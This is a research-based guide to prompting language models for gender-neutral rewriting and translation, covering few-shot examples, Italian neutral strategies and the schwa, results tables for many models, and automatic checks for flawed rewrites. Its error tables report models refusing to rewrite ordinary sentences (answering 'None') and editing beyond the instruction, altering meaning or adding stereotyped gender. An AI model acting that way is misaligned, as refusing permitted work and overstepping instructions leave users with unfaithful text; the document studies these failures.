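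To measure the effect, the researchers trained a program to predict people's occupations from the rewritten biographies. Its gender bias fell by 89% for nurses and 62% for surgeons when GPT-4o used the retrieved sentences, compared with 44% and 12% without them. So giving a newer model sentences to imitate can help with at least one kind of rewriting. But GPT-4o had to follow these sentences as templates, which is much more restrictive than seeing examples in a few-shot prompt.

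The templates also altered the facts. One original sentence said only that a nurse had earned a master's degree from the University of South Alabama. The new version added that she had completed "her undergraduate studies at [University]", with the placeholder still in the text. GPT-4o also added material when it had no template. Where the original said only that patients rated a surgeon highly, GPT-4o called the ratings "a testament to her proficiency and dedication". An instruction to change nothing else would be at least as important here as any example.

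Newer models may have a larger advantage over rules in deciding which pronouns to change. Schaefer and Roberts (2025), in *Gender-Neutral Large Language Models for Medical Applications*, asked Llama 3.1 405B to identify whom or what a marked pronoun referred to in the abstracts of medical papers. The prompt included grammatical background and an instruction to give only the answer. The model was right about 99% of the time. Sun and colleagues' rules do not attempt this kind of judgement, and the pronoun-only test did not measure GPT-3.5 Turbo's ability to make it, because every gendered pronoun in that test had to change.

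For a current model, examples are probably most useful for settling choices that the instruction leaves open, such as whether to use "themselves" or "themself", and for showing exceptions. They are less necessary for changes like "his bike" to "their bike".

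## Few-shot prompting in languages with grammatical gender

Italian has no word like singular "they" that can replace a gendered word without changing the rest of the sentence. Writers can avoid marking gender in two main ways, which *GFG* (Frenda, Piergentili and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with "i professori", the masculine generic for professors. They can reword in established Italian, as in "il corpo docente" ("the teaching body") or "coloro che insegnano" ("those who teach"). They can also use a new ending such as the schwa, "ə", which turns both "il professore" and "la professoressa" into "lə professorə".

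New endings appear mostly in informal writing, so institutions normally reword the sentence instead. The table shows strategies that Piergentili and colleagues listed in a prompt for rewriting Italian.

| Strategy | Italian example | English equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Collective noun | la cittadinanza | the citizenry |
| Neutral noun | la persona interessata | the person concerned |
| Noun with one form for everyone | ogni giudice | every judge |
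| Relative clause | chi ha svolto attività di pesca | those who have worked in fishing |
| Impersonal verb | si consiglia | it is advisable |
| Passive | l'accesso è consentito | access is permitted |
| Imperative | allega il documento | attach the document |

Italian offers so many options that an instruction to "use gender-neutral language" is much less specific than it is in English. Examples can show which strategies a writer prefers and how far a rewrite may depart from the original.

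### GPT-4 as a translator into Italian

The early evidence comes from translation, where a system working from English has to find neutral Italian wording just as a rewriter does.

*A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation* compared a 2023 version of GPT-4 with two commercial translation systems, Amazon Translate and DeepL, on 750 English sentences from the European Parliament that did not specify people's gender. Three of the researchers, all native Italian speakers, checked the output for the same 200 sentences by hand for each system and prompt.

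Given an ordinary translation request, all three systems produced gendered Italian about 97% of the time, mostly in the masculine. The few neutral translations occurred largely because a literal translation happened to avoid gendered words.

The researchers then gave GPT-4 three examples. In the simplest prompt, each example consisted of an English sentence, a translation labelled "gendered" and another labelled "neutral", with no other instructions. Two longer prompts had GPT-4 first identify the expressions that could cause trouble and then replace them. With every prompt, about 65–70% of the translations were fully neutral, and another 15% or so were partly neutral. The simplest prompt, at around 300 tokens, did about as well as the longer ones, which had between 560 and 781.

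The ordinary request did not mention gender, while the few-shot prompts both made clear that the translation should be neutral and showed how to make it so. The jump from 3% to about 70% therefore does not isolate the effect of the examples. A zero-shot prompt that asked for neutral Italian would have separated the effect of asking for neutrality from the effect of showing it, but the researchers did not test one.

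The evaluators also rated whether the neutral wording was fluent and kept the meaning of the English. With the best prompts, they rated more than 60% of it as good and 20–30% as borderline or not fully satisfactory. If these rates also hold for the fully neutral translations, only a little over 40% of all translations were both fully neutral and good.

One borderline case was "chi ha redatto la relazione" ("who wrote the report") for "the rapporteur", since a rapporteur presents a report but may not have written it. In another sentence, GPT-4 turned "journalists" into "persone che lavorano nel giornalismo" ("people who work in journalism") and used "persone" again for human rights activists. Two evaluators disliked the repetition but disagreed about whether the sentence was acceptable. The third rejected it, partly because someone can work in journalism without being a journalist.

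The evaluators agreed almost perfectly on whether a translation was neutral, partly neutral or gendered (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they often disagreed on how acceptable it was. The kappa for acceptability was only 0.48, even though the measure treats a near miss as less serious than a complete disagreement. An editor who writes the examples for a prompt therefore sets a standard that other competent editors may not share.

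#### Examples that contain words from the test

If a prompt's examples include the same nouns as the test, a model can do well by copying the answers. To check for this, the researchers wrote two versions of their three examples. One version used expressions that occurred more than 20 times in the test sentences, such as "MEPs", "politicians" and "everyone". The other used words that never occurred there, such as "writers", "employees" and "musicians".

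GPT-4 neutralised about as many sentences when their nouns did not appear in the examples as when they did, although its wording was slightly less acceptable. This suggests that it had learned more than replacements for particular nouns. For instance, after seeing "degli scrittori" ("of the writers") become "di chi scrive" ("of those who write"), it could use similar constructions for other professions.

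This was a limited test of generalisation, however, because the two sets of examples used almost identical sentences with different nouns, and both had the formal style of the test sentences. The result does not show that examples from parliamentary debates would help a model rewrite a hospital leaflet.

### Short and detailed prompts for rewriting Italian

Piergentili and colleagues tested rewriting directly. They gave models 750 Italian sentences, all with gendered words that needed to change, and compared a short prompt with a detailed one. The short prompt asked in one sentence for gender-neutral language without masculine or feminine forms. The detailed prompt included the strategies in the table above and instructions to preserve the meaning, keep proper names and avoid both the schwa and paired forms such as "il professore o la professoressa".

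Each prompt had an Italian and an English version, and all four included the same eight examples. The table shows the percentage of rewrites that GPT-4o, acting as judge, labelled neutral. Each model's best score is in bold.

| Model | Short, Italian | Short, English | Detailed, Italian | Detailed, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.3 | **89.1** | 73.7 | 75.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.9 | **57.2** | 52.4 | 50.9 |
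| Qwen3 32B | **54.7** | 52.8 | 42.7 | 45.1 |
| Phi 4 14B | 47.5 | 47.2 | 47.2 | **50.3** |
| LLaMAntino 8B | 28.9 | 31.1 | **46.5** | 45.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.6 | **34.7** | 34.4 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 32.3 | 31.1 | **33.5** | 32.7 |
| Velvet 14B | 32.4 | **34.3** | 30.5 | 26.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.8 | 28.3 | 32.3 | **32.4** |
| Qwen3 4B | 23.9 | 19.9 | **25.6** | 24.3 |
| Minerva 7B | 20.7 | **22.8** | 22.7 | 21.1 |
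| Average | 39.0 | 40.8 | 40.1 | 39.6 |

No prompt was consistently best, and the four averages are within two percentage points of one another. The short English prompt did best with five of the eleven models, more than any other prompt. With 750 sentences, two prompts can differ by up to about five points by chance, so most of the differences in the table are weak evidence that one prompt is better than another.

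#### When the prompt made a difference

The prompt's language had the largest effect on GPT-4.1, OpenAI's model from April 2025. With the short prompt, it scored 75.33% in Italian and 89.07% in English, a gap too large to be chance. The two versions of the prompt have the same meaning, and Piergentili and colleagues do not explain the difference. For every other model, changing the language shifted the score by less than five points. These results do not support the common worry that Italian text needs Italian instructions, or a general rule in favour of English.

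The amount of detail in the prompt mattered more, but its effect depended on the model. With the detailed prompt, the share of sentences neutralised rose by 15–18 percentage points for LLaMAntino, a model adapted for Italian, and fell by 8–12 points for Qwen3 32B.

The BERTScores, which measure similarity to the original sentence, suggest why. With the detailed prompt, Qwen3 32B's average score rose from about 0.91 to 0.95, so it was changing less. The instructions about preserving meaning may have influenced it more than the list of strategies did. LLaMAntino's score fell from about 0.90 to 0.88 with the same prompt, so it was changing more.

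GPT-4.1 also reworded the text more with the short English prompt, which gave its best result. Its BERTScore was 0.932 with that prompt, compared with 0.951–0.955 with the other prompts. The professional rewrites averaged 0.933, so the extra changes were probably the ones that neutral Italian requires.

The 89.07% figure is probably still too high, because it is the best of four results on the same sentences and the other three average about 75%. Even if it were accurate, and errors were independent, only about 31% of documents with ten such sentences would be completely neutral.

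Most open-weight models did much worse, usually because they left gendered words in place, not because they invented content. The best of them, Llama 3.3 70B, neutralised 57.2% of sentences with its best prompt. In the Qwen3 family, the average over the four prompts rose from 23% for the smallest model to 49% for the largest, although the 14B model did no better than the 8B one. Training on Italian did not make up for small size. Minerva, Velvet and LLaMAntino averaged only 22–38%, even though they altered the sentences more than most other models did.

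Every prompt contained the same eight examples, so the experiment cannot show how much the examples helped. Piergentili and colleagues also fine-tuned some of the smaller models, and several of these then neutralised more sentences than Llama 3.3 70B had.

### Knowing that a sentence should be neutral

A model might leave gendered words in place because it does not detect that they should change, or because it cannot produce a neutral alternative. To separate these possibilities, Savoldi and colleagues had five open-weight models first label each English sentence "gendered" or "neutral", depending on whether it specified anyone's gender. The models then translated the sentence into Italian, Spanish, German or Greek in a way that matched the label.

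The models were good at labelling, but they often wrote "neutral" and then produced a gendered translation. In many combinations of model and language, fewer than half of the translations that followed a "neutral" label were actually neutral. The main obstacle was finding neutral wording, which examples can demonstrate but a repeated instruction to be neutral cannot.

Every prompt in the main experiment had four examples, two with gendered translations and two with neutral ones. The researchers varied whether the prompt also included a sentence giving the model the role of a specialist in gender-neutral translation, and whether it included a list of strategies. The models translated most neutrally with both additions and least neutrally with neither, and the larger models improved the most. Without either addition, Llama 3.3 70B did no better than much smaller models.

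This seems to conflict with the results for rewriting, where a detailed prompt did not help Llama 3.3 70B. The number of examples may explain the difference. The rewriting prompts had eight examples of the task, whereas the translation prompts had only two with neutral output, so a list of strategies may have helped more in translation. The tasks also differ in other ways, and nobody has tested this explanation.

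Savoldi and colleagues then estimated how much each token in the prompt contributed to the output of their strongest model, Qwen 2.5 72B. When the model chose a label, the task definition mattered most. When it wrote a translation, the most influential parts included the list of strategies and the Italian, Spanish, German or Greek answers in the two neutral examples. The method estimates influence from the model's internal calculations, which is weaker evidence than removing an example and observing the result, but it suggests that prompt writers should take particular care over the answers in their examples.

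In preliminary tests with zero, two and four examples, adding examples improved translation quality, mainly because the models made fewer errors in the output format. Two and four examples gave similar results. The researchers report these comparisons for quality and format but not for neutrality, so here too the effect of examples on neutral wording is unmeasured.

### Asking for the schwa

The clearest evidence that examples help comes from a study of rewriting Italian with the schwa ("ə"). In *Fine-Tuning vs Prompting Techniques for Gender-Fair Rewriting of Machine Translations*, Mainardi, Garcea and Barrón-Cedeño (2025) gave models between zero and 32 examples and asked them to replace masculine and feminine endings with "ə" in words that referred to people. For instance, "I cittadini devono essere tutelati" ("Citizens must be protected") should become "ə cittadinə devono essere tutelatə".

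They used a test set and scores from an earlier project by Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation with Neomorphemes and Large Language Models*. The test set lists every word that should take a new ending. If it lists *A* words, and a model's output contains *F* words with the new ending, *C* of them correct, then the two main scores are

$$\text{combined accuracy} = \frac{C}{A} \qquad \text{misuse} = \frac{F - C}{A}$$

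Combined accuracy is the share of the listed words that the model got right. Misuse covers new endings in the wrong place or form. It can exceed 100% because a model can add the schwa to any number of words that should not have it.

Two chat models benefited from examples in the published comparison. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 8.81% to 23.60%, and Ministral 8B rose from 16.74% to 30.82%. However, the zero-shot scores come from a 100-sentence pilot and the few-shot scores from the full test of 841 sentences. The pilot sentences may have been easier, since they averaged about 2.3 listed words each, compared with 2.9 in the full test.

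The pilot alone allows a fairer comparison. The table shows misused forms as a share of all new forms in the output, for versions of the two models compressed to eight bits per weight.

| Examples in the prompt | Llama: combined accuracy | Llama: new forms misused | Ministral: combined accuracy | Ministral: new forms misused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 87% | 17% | 85% |
| 2 | 23% | 56% | 30% | 53% |
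| 4 | 28% | 44% | 29% | 45% |
| 8 | 32% | 50% | 39% | 45% |
| 16 | 32% | 50% | 41% | 42% |
| 32 | 30% | 50% | 46% | 40% |

Measured this way, the gains were larger than in the published comparison. Of about 227 words that needed the schwa, Llama got 19 right without examples and 72 with eight. Ministral improved from 38 without examples to 105 with 32. The first two examples helped most, especially in reducing misuse. Llama stopped improving after eight examples, while Ministral continued to improve. Differences of a few points could be due to chance, and the researchers chose the examples at random, so a different selection could change how the results vary with the number of examples.

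Neither model became reliable. On the full test, the misuse scores were 28.32% for Llama and 25.45% for Ministral. These scores are percentages of the words that should have changed, so they understate how often a schwa was wrong. As a share of the new forms the models wrote, misuse was about 55% for Llama and 45% for Ministral.

Some errors came from applying the schwa ending too widely. "Atleta" ("athlete") already has the same singular form for men and women, but it became "atletə" in one output. Other errors came from leaving some gendered words unchanged, as in "Lə miə amicə tedesca" ("My German friend"), where "tedesca" is still feminine.

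Examples did not help the models without chat training. BLOOMZ, mT0 and IT5 produced almost no correct schwas, and the best of them reached 0.40% on the full test. Extra examples often made their output worse. The cause may be their age or size rather than the lack of chat training, because they were older and mostly smaller than the two chat models. One of the smallest, a version of IT5, outperformed both chat models after fine-tuning.

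#### GPT-4 and the schwa

Piergentili and colleagues had earlier tested the schwa in translations from English by a January 2024 version of GPT-4. The model's combined accuracy was 28.24% with an instruction alone and 58.78% with eight examples in the best format. In that format, GPT-4 wrote an ordinary gendered translation before writing a version with the schwa, so the intermediate step may account for some of the gain.

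The format and number of examples also affected how models failed. Mixtral, an open-weight model, overused the schwa when it had only one example. It translated "I hope the shaman can help us" as "Sperə che lə sciamanə possa aiutarci". The schwa belongs in "lə sciamanə" ("the shaman"), but not in "spero" ("I hope"), which is the same whatever the speaker's gender. The single example apparently introduced the new character without making clear which words need it. More examples reduced this misuse.

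### Why a rare convention needs more examples

Five examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy with singular "they" by about 1.6 percentage points, while eight examples roughly doubled GPT-4's score with the schwa. The two gains are not directly comparable because the tasks and models differ, but there are good reasons to expect a large difference.

GPT-3.5 Turbo had little room for improvement because it was already right about 96% of the time without examples, so adding them could raise its accuracy by about four percentage points at most.

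Another is familiarity. Singular "they" is common in English text, so a model has seen its forms in many kinds of sentences, while the schwa is rare. Piergentili and colleagues searched the public fine-tuning data of Tower, a translation model, and found the character only three times, always in English text. Without examples in the prompt, Tower never wrote a schwa. Rare characters can also change how a model splits a word into tokens, so "amicə" may be split differently from "amico" or "amica", and the model then has to produce an unfamiliar sequence of tokens. Examples put such sequences in the prompt, where the model can copy them.

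The same pattern appears in English when the pronouns are rare. In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025), models handled "he" and "she" accurately and consistently, but they were less accurate with new pronouns and varied more from run to run. Many models replaced the new pronouns with "he" or "she".

The third reason is that an instruction to use the schwa does not specify the rules. Mainardi and colleagues had to write several pages of guidelines because Italian has no agreed standard for using it. The table gives some of their choices.

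| Standard forms | With the schwa | What a model has to know |
|---|---|---|
| il maestro, la maestra ("the teacher") | lə maestrə | Both the article and the noun change |
| i maestri, le maestre ("the teachers") | ə maestrə | The plural has a different article |
| l'atleta ("the athlete") | l'atleta | The singular is already neutral |
| gli atleti, le atlete ("the athletes") | ə atletə | The plural is not |
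| lo studente, la studentessa ("the student") | lə studente | Only the article changes |
| la persona ("the person") | la persona | The noun has a fixed gender |

Other writers follow different rules. In the earlier translation tests, plurals ended in "ɜ" instead of "ə", and "studente" took a new ending. "Studentə" would therefore be correct under one set of rules and wrong under the other. Even a perfectly capable model cannot reliably follow the intended rules unless the prompt includes them or examples of them.

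Established neutral Italian uses common words such as "persona" and "cittadinanza", so a model does not need to learn new forms, but it still has to find a suitable paraphrase. Examples should therefore help more than they do for singular "they" and less than they do for the schwa. The published experiments are consistent with this, but none of them directly measures the benefit of examples for established neutral Italian.

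### Other languages and newer models

Results for Italian do not necessarily hold for other languages with grammatical gender. In Savoldi and colleagues' translation test, the same five models produced more neutral translations in German and Spanish than in Italian and Greek. Their overall translation quality was also worst in Greek, but they translated into Italian about as well as into German and Spanish. The researchers suggest that the models did well in German because inclusive wording is more widespread in that language, which would give them more of it to learn from.

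German also has new pronouns, and models use some much less accurately than others. *GRUFF* (2026), which tests how faithfully models use pronouns in German, reports average scores of about 23% for "en" and 61–67% for "xier", depending on the accompanying neutral articles and nouns. Scores varied widely around these averages. The models also tended to use "er" ("he") or "sie" ("she") for some occupations in a pattern that suggested stereotyping. The test measured pronoun choice rather than the rewriting of whole sentences, so its scores are not comparable with those for Italian.

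The newest models with published scores for gender-neutral rewriting in Italian appear to be GPT-4.1 and the Qwen3 models, all from April 2025. Comparable 2026 results for German, Spanish or Portuguese are also hard to find. Current models may well succeed more often without examples, particularly with established wording. If a convention has several competing versions, the prompt will still need to specify which one to use, even with stronger models.

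### Examples for an Italian prompt

For a document in established Italian, a few short examples could cover the choices that cause the most trouble.

| Input | Rewrite | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Gli iscritti devono pagare entro venerdì. | Le persone iscritte devono pagare entro venerdì. | "Those enrolled must pay by Friday": a neutral noun replaces a masculine generic |
| I cittadini sono stati consultati. | La cittadinanza è stata consultata. | "The citizens were consulted": "consultata" is feminine only because "cittadinanza" is |
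| Sono stato informato ieri. | Ho ricevuto l'informazione ieri. | "I was informed yesterday": a different verb avoids marking the speaker's gender |
| Siamo lieti che tutti i colleghi siano d'accordo. | Ci fa piacere che ogni collega sia d'accordo. | "We are glad that all our colleagues agree": every gendered word has to change |
| La ministra è arrivata con i suoi collaboratori. | La ministra è arrivata con il suo staff. | "The minister arrived with her assistants": a known woman stays female, but the group becomes neutral |
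| Il treno è partito a mezzogiorno. | Il treno è partito a mezzogiorno. | "The train left at noon": the masculine forms do not refer to a person |

The fifth example belongs in the prompt only if the instruction is to keep the gender of known people. These examples are untested, and an editor should replace some of them with sentences from the documents being rewritten. For the schwa, the examples should also show the singular and plural articles, a noun that keeps its usual form, and a verb such as "spero" that must stay unchanged.

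Eight examples are a reasonable starting point for either kind of prompt. An editor can then try two and sixteen on the same sample of sentences, because the best number differed even between two chat models of the same size.

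## What models add, drop or leave unchanged, and how to catch it

Even with good examples in the prompt, a model makes some errors, and different errors need different checks. It can miss a needed change, make an unneeded one, or use the wrong neutral form, such as "they" where "their" belongs. It can also remove information or refuse to rewrite the text.

Rarrick and colleagues published examples from their test of GPT-3.5 Turbo on English pronouns.

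| Error | Original | GPT-3.5 Turbo's output |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong neutral form | The secretary noted down what *her* boss had said. | The secretary noted down what *they* boss had said. |
| Unneeded edit | I *have* never heard of him before that. | I *had* never heard of them before that. |
| Unneeded edit | … the critical tone *your* House has adopted … | … the critical tone *their* House has adopted … |
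| Refusal to edit | He has no capacity to be a teacher. | none |

The change from "have" to "had" arguably improves the grammar, but it violates the prompt's instruction to modify nothing else. The change from "your" to "their" is worse because it alters the meaning of a sentence that still reads naturally.

Lost content is also hard to notice in a fluent sentence. GPT-3.5 Turbo should have written "In this respect I believe that they have been very successful", but it left out "I believe that", which turned the speaker's opinion into a plain statement. Another rewrite should have begun "Jim was able to hold back their anger", but the model replaced "Jim" with "They", so the reader no longer knows who kept calm.

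The pronouns GPT-4 missed in the sentences translated from Turkish were usually possessives such as "his" or "her". Missed changes are a bigger problem with nouns, as in "The actress forgot their lines", and in languages such as Italian. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) tested four open-weight models on two sets of gender-neutral tasks and reports that 40% of the outputs were fully neutral and 38% were still fully gendered. The other 22% presumably mixed neutral and gendered wording, which is easy to overlook because the sentence has visibly changed.

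### What the five examples cured

Rarrick and colleagues also counted GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors with the zero-shot prompt and with the few-shot prompt, which added five examples. The table shows their counts summed across the four source languages.

| Error | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong form of "they", as in "they boss" | 16 | 1 |
| Verb that does not agree, as in "Does they" | 13 | 11 |
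| "Themselves" instead of "them" | 20 | 4 |
| Added or removed commas and other corrections | 6 | 0 |
| Other changes unrelated to gender | 73 | 56 |
| "None" | 41 | 42 |
| Total | 169 | 114 |

Wrong neutral forms (the first three rows) fell from 49 to 16. Changes unrelated to gender fell by only about a quarter, and "none" answers did not fall. An example can show that "her boss" becomes "their boss", but a few examples can't cover every word the model might change by mistake.

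The counts also help explain why the few-shot failures had more wrong words on average. The examples removed many one-word mistakes, so the share of errors that were "none" answers rose from 24% to 37%.

The counts are reliable only as a rough pattern because some don't match their printed totals. The few-shot errors for Turkish add up to 8, but the printed total is 4. Those for Hungarian add up to 29, but the printed total is 19. Rarrick and colleagues printed the same totals in both versions of the paper. The table above uses the individual counts.

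The counts also don't match the published accuracy scores. With the zero-shot prompt, 4.41% of the Persian rewrites failed. The test included at least 580 Persian sentences, each in at least two versions, so there should have been at least about 51 failures, but the error table lists only 27.

#### Longer sentences

The Finnish data had the most changes unrelated to gender, 33 with the zero-shot prompt and 32 with the few-shot prompt. Its sentences were longer, so the model had more text to modify. If a model wrongly changed one word in a thousand, each independently, it would make at least one such error in 1% of 10-word sentences and almost 4% of 40-word sentences.

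The examples seem to have helped less where sentences were long. The number of changes unrelated to gender fell from 16 to 4 for Turkish and from 16 to 10 for Hungarian, but stayed almost the same for Finnish. But it rose from 8 to 10 for Persian, so length cannot be the only reason.

GPT-4 seems to have made this kind of error much less often. The annotator who reviewed its Turkish mistakes found only one case where it had changed other wording. Its prompt was much more detailed than GPT-3.5 Turbo's and included repeated instructions to change nothing else, so the prompt may explain part of the improvement.

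### Gendered words that the original did not contain

A model can also make a text more gendered. Kotek and colleagues tested this with the texts in *ProText*, which are mostly short messages averaging 66 words. In April 2025 they asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite each text in a journalistic style and, separately, to make it more humorous. Neither prompt mentioned gender. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled the pronouns in the outputs, and people checked its labels.

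When the original used "he" or "she" for the main person, the models changed that person's gender in fewer than 5% of cases. When the original used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added a gendered one. These additions followed stereotypes, such as "he" for a doctor and "she" for a nurse. For neutral descriptions such as "healthcare worker", the models used "he" more often than "she".

| Original | Rewrite | Model |
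|---|---|---|
| the same *salesperson* had a huge smile | the *salesman*, beaming with success | GPT-4o |
| *They've* been on top of everything | *she* has meticulously managed all details | GPT-4o |
| the *social worker* did mention | the nice *lady* did mention | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| cooking dinner for *the* husband | *her* husband arrived home | GPT-4o |

In the second text, GPT-4o kept "they" for Mrs. Thompson inside a quotation but wrote "she" everywhere else. In the last text, the model apparently treated the cook, Eli Thompson, as a woman because Eli has a husband.

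The models also invented a gender for some of the messages' supposed writers. When one writer mentioned a visit to a barber, GPT-4o described a client who had "his hair and beard trimmed". Errors involving writers, spouses and other people outside the main test affected about 2.2% of the data.

Kotek and colleagues found that models sometimes removed gender without being asked, but only when it went against a stereotype or the occupation had no strong stereotype. For example, models removed the masculine pronouns for a male florist and a male hairdresser. If a model did this throughout a large collection of text, the result would be more stereotyped than the original, because male florists would become gender-neutral while female nurses stayed female.

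*ProText* does not show how often these models add gendered words when a prompt asks for neutral wording, though such an instruction would probably prevent many of the additions. Its results suggest that an editor who wants a text both livelier and gender-neutral should make the style changes first, then neutralise the result and check it against the original.

### Over-editing in other tasks

Models make unneeded edits in many tasks besides gender-neutral rewriting. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to apply Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, which concerns opinionated or loaded language. They compared GPT-4's corrections to 200 passages with those Wikipedia editors had made.

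Not counting very common words, GPT-4 added or removed an average of 13.88 words per passage, compared with 3.79 for the editors. The editors mostly deleted words, while GPT-4 added more than it deleted.

The researchers measured how far the deletions agreed. If *A* is the set of words that GPT-4 removed and *B* is the set that the editor removed, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|B|}$$

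GPT-4 removed many words that the editor kept, so its average precision was 0.37. Its average recall was 0.79, which means that it removed most of the words that the editor removed.

The table shows the results for two kinds of prompt. One asked for a correction directly, and the other had GPT-4 criticise the passage before revising it. The researchers tried each with and without an instruction to change as few words as possible.

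| Prompt | Added instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | No | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Direct | Yes | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Criticism first | No | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Criticism first | Yes | 0.36 | 0.82 |

The instruction reduced unneeded edits but also made GPT-4 miss more of the words that editors had removed. It helped even with the direct prompt, which already called for minimal changes. The rewriting test did not include few-shot prompts, so it cannot show whether examples would have helped more.

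One caption mentioned "the noted photographer Mathew Brady". With the criticism-first prompt, GPT-4 replaced "noted" with "widely recognized for his contributions to photography". The new wording is just as flattering, and it adds a gendered pronoun that the caption did not have.

Some of the extra edits that lowered precision may have been right, because a single editor corrected each passage and may have left some problems unfixed. Two of the researchers checked 48 of GPT-4's rewrites and found needless additions in 14 and needless removals in 3, but no invented facts. Most of the additions were hedges or attempts to mention another side of the issue.

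#### Evidence from newer models

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in newer models. They gave 86 student essays about self-driving cars, each with an expert's feedback, to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. Even when the prompt asked for minimal edits, the edited essays had 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns than the originals.

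One student argued that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready for them. When asked to correct only the grammar, Claude Haiku reversed this comparison, writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It also dropped "perhaps" but kept the conclusion that America was not ready, which no longer followed. The model had also been given feedback, which may have encouraged larger changes than the instruction alone would have. However, the models' use of emotional language shifted even more without feedback.

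Computer code provides a more exact test, because researchers can insert a bug and know the smallest possible fix. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, did this with 400 programming problems and found that even strong models such as GPT-5.5 rewrote more than necessary. Telling the models to preserve the original code reduced average excess editing by about a third, from 0.195 to 0.131, and slightly increased the share of correct repairs. Larger models and more reasoning did not consistently bring the same improvement.

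*Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) attributes over-editing to training. A model first learns to predict likely text and then to follow instructions flexibly, and both stages encourage fluent writing over preserving awkward wording. Standard tests of grammar correction penalise a wrong change more heavily than a missed error. The same priority makes sense for gender-neutral rewriting, since an editor can search for a leftover "he" but not for a missing fact.

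English Wikipedia now bans using generative AI to write or rewrite articles. Engadget's *Wikipedia has banned AI-generated articles* reports that editors may still use a model to refine their own writing if they check the result. According to the policy, models "can go beyond what you ask of them and change the meaning".

Repeated editing makes the damage worse. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long editing tasks in 52 professional fields. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content after 20 interactions. At a steady rate, that would be about 1.4% per interaction. These tasks were more demanding than replacing pronouns, but the result is a good reason to retry a failed rewrite from the original text.

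### Five ways to check a rewrite

A short program can run the first four checks below on every sentence and pass the suspicious ones to a person.

The program should flag **empty answers**, including blank outputs, "none" and comments given instead of a rewrite. "None" is acceptable if the original had nothing to change, so the program should search the original for gendered words before accepting that answer.

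**Comparing sentence lengths** quickly finds large omissions, such as the missing "I believe that", and needs no word list. Singular "they" usually replaces a single word, so most English pronoun rewrites have the same number of words as the original. A reasonable starting rule is to flag any sentence whose length changes by more than 10%. This check cannot detect a substitution such as "their" for "your".

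A search for gendered words should cover pronouns, nouns and titles, and should separate words the model added from words it kept from the original. An added gendered word is almost always a mistake, but a kept one may be correct, such as "women" in the description of Dr Ortiz's study.

Rarrick and colleagues published the word list they used to find sentences for GATE X-E, but they did not design it for checking rewrites. The printed list includes "woman", "wife" and "chairwoman" but omits "man", "husband", "chairman" and "hers". An editor could combine it with the longer lists that Bartl and Leavy compiled for rule-based rewriting.

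A program can align the original with the rewrite word by word, as in a calculation of word error rate, and list every difference. It then removes the expected changes, such as "he" to "they", "her" to "their" or "them", "is" to "are", and any approved noun replacements. A person needs to check the remaining differences.

Ashkinaze and colleagues used a similar comparison but ignored very common words. Ignoring them would be a mistake here, because lists of common words usually include pronouns and often "not".

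A person should compare the original and rewritten versions of each flagged sentence side by side, with the differences marked, and decide whether each change was needed to make the sentence gender-neutral.

### The checks applied to a flawed rewrite

Suppose a hospital wants to neutralise all the gendered words in a notice and sends a model one sentence at a time. The sentences and errors below are invented, but most of the errors follow the patterns above. "Chairman" is on the list of gendered words.

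| Original | Flawed rewrite | Automatic checks that flag it |
|---|---|---|
| The new chairman will choose his own deputy. | The new chairman will choose their own deputy. | Gendered words |
| Each nurse must sign her own timetable. | Each nurse must sign they own timetable. | Word comparison |
| I believe that she has finished her training. | They have finished their training. | Length, word comparison |
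| He will reply to your complaint on Monday. | They will reply to their complaint on Monday. | Word comparison |
| She may not work alone at night. | None | Empty answer, length, word comparison |
| Does he work on Sundays? | Does they work on Sundays? | None of them |
| Visitors should wait for the doctor until he is free. | Visitors should wait for the doctor until they are free. | None of them |

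The word comparison finds only differences, so it would miss the unchanged "chairman" in the first sentence. The search for gendered words would wrongly pass the fifth rewrite, because the answer "None" contains no gendered words.

The word comparison catches "they own timetable" because "they" is not an expected replacement for "her". It would miss "them own timetable", because "them" is a correct replacement for "her" in other sentences and the list of expected changes doesn't account for context.

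"Does they work on Sundays?" passes every automatic check because the error is a word the model failed to change. Adding a search for combinations such as "does they", "they has" and "they was" would find the simplest cases, but not "They sing in the shower and dances in the dark", where the verb is too far from the pronoun.

The last rewrite is grammatical, and every replacement is on the list of expected changes. But it now seems to tell visitors to wait until they themselves are free. A better version is "Visitors should wait until the doctor is free." To catch such errors, the program could flag every sentence where the model has added "they" and another person or a group is mentioned. This would produce many false alarms, but there may be no simpler way to find sentences whose meaning has changed.

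Judging roughly from the few-shot error counts, the word comparison should expose about 103 of the 114 errors in GPT-3.5 Turbo's output, or 90%, but not the 11 involving verb agreement. The sentences behind these counts contained no gendered nouns, so checking a document with gendered nouns would depend more on the word search.

The checks also flag good rewrites. In the hospital announcement, changing "before she goes on leave" to "before going on leave" avoids an ambiguous "they", but the comparison would list it as an unexpected difference. A reader can approve such a change in a few seconds.

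### What readers may miss

People do not always notice unneeded edits, even with the original in front of them. Ashkinaze and colleagues showed 147 members of the public original Wikipedia passages alongside an editor's correction and GPT-4's, with the differences marked but without revealing who made which correction. Participants judged GPT-4's version more neutral about 70% of the time and more fluent 61% of the time.

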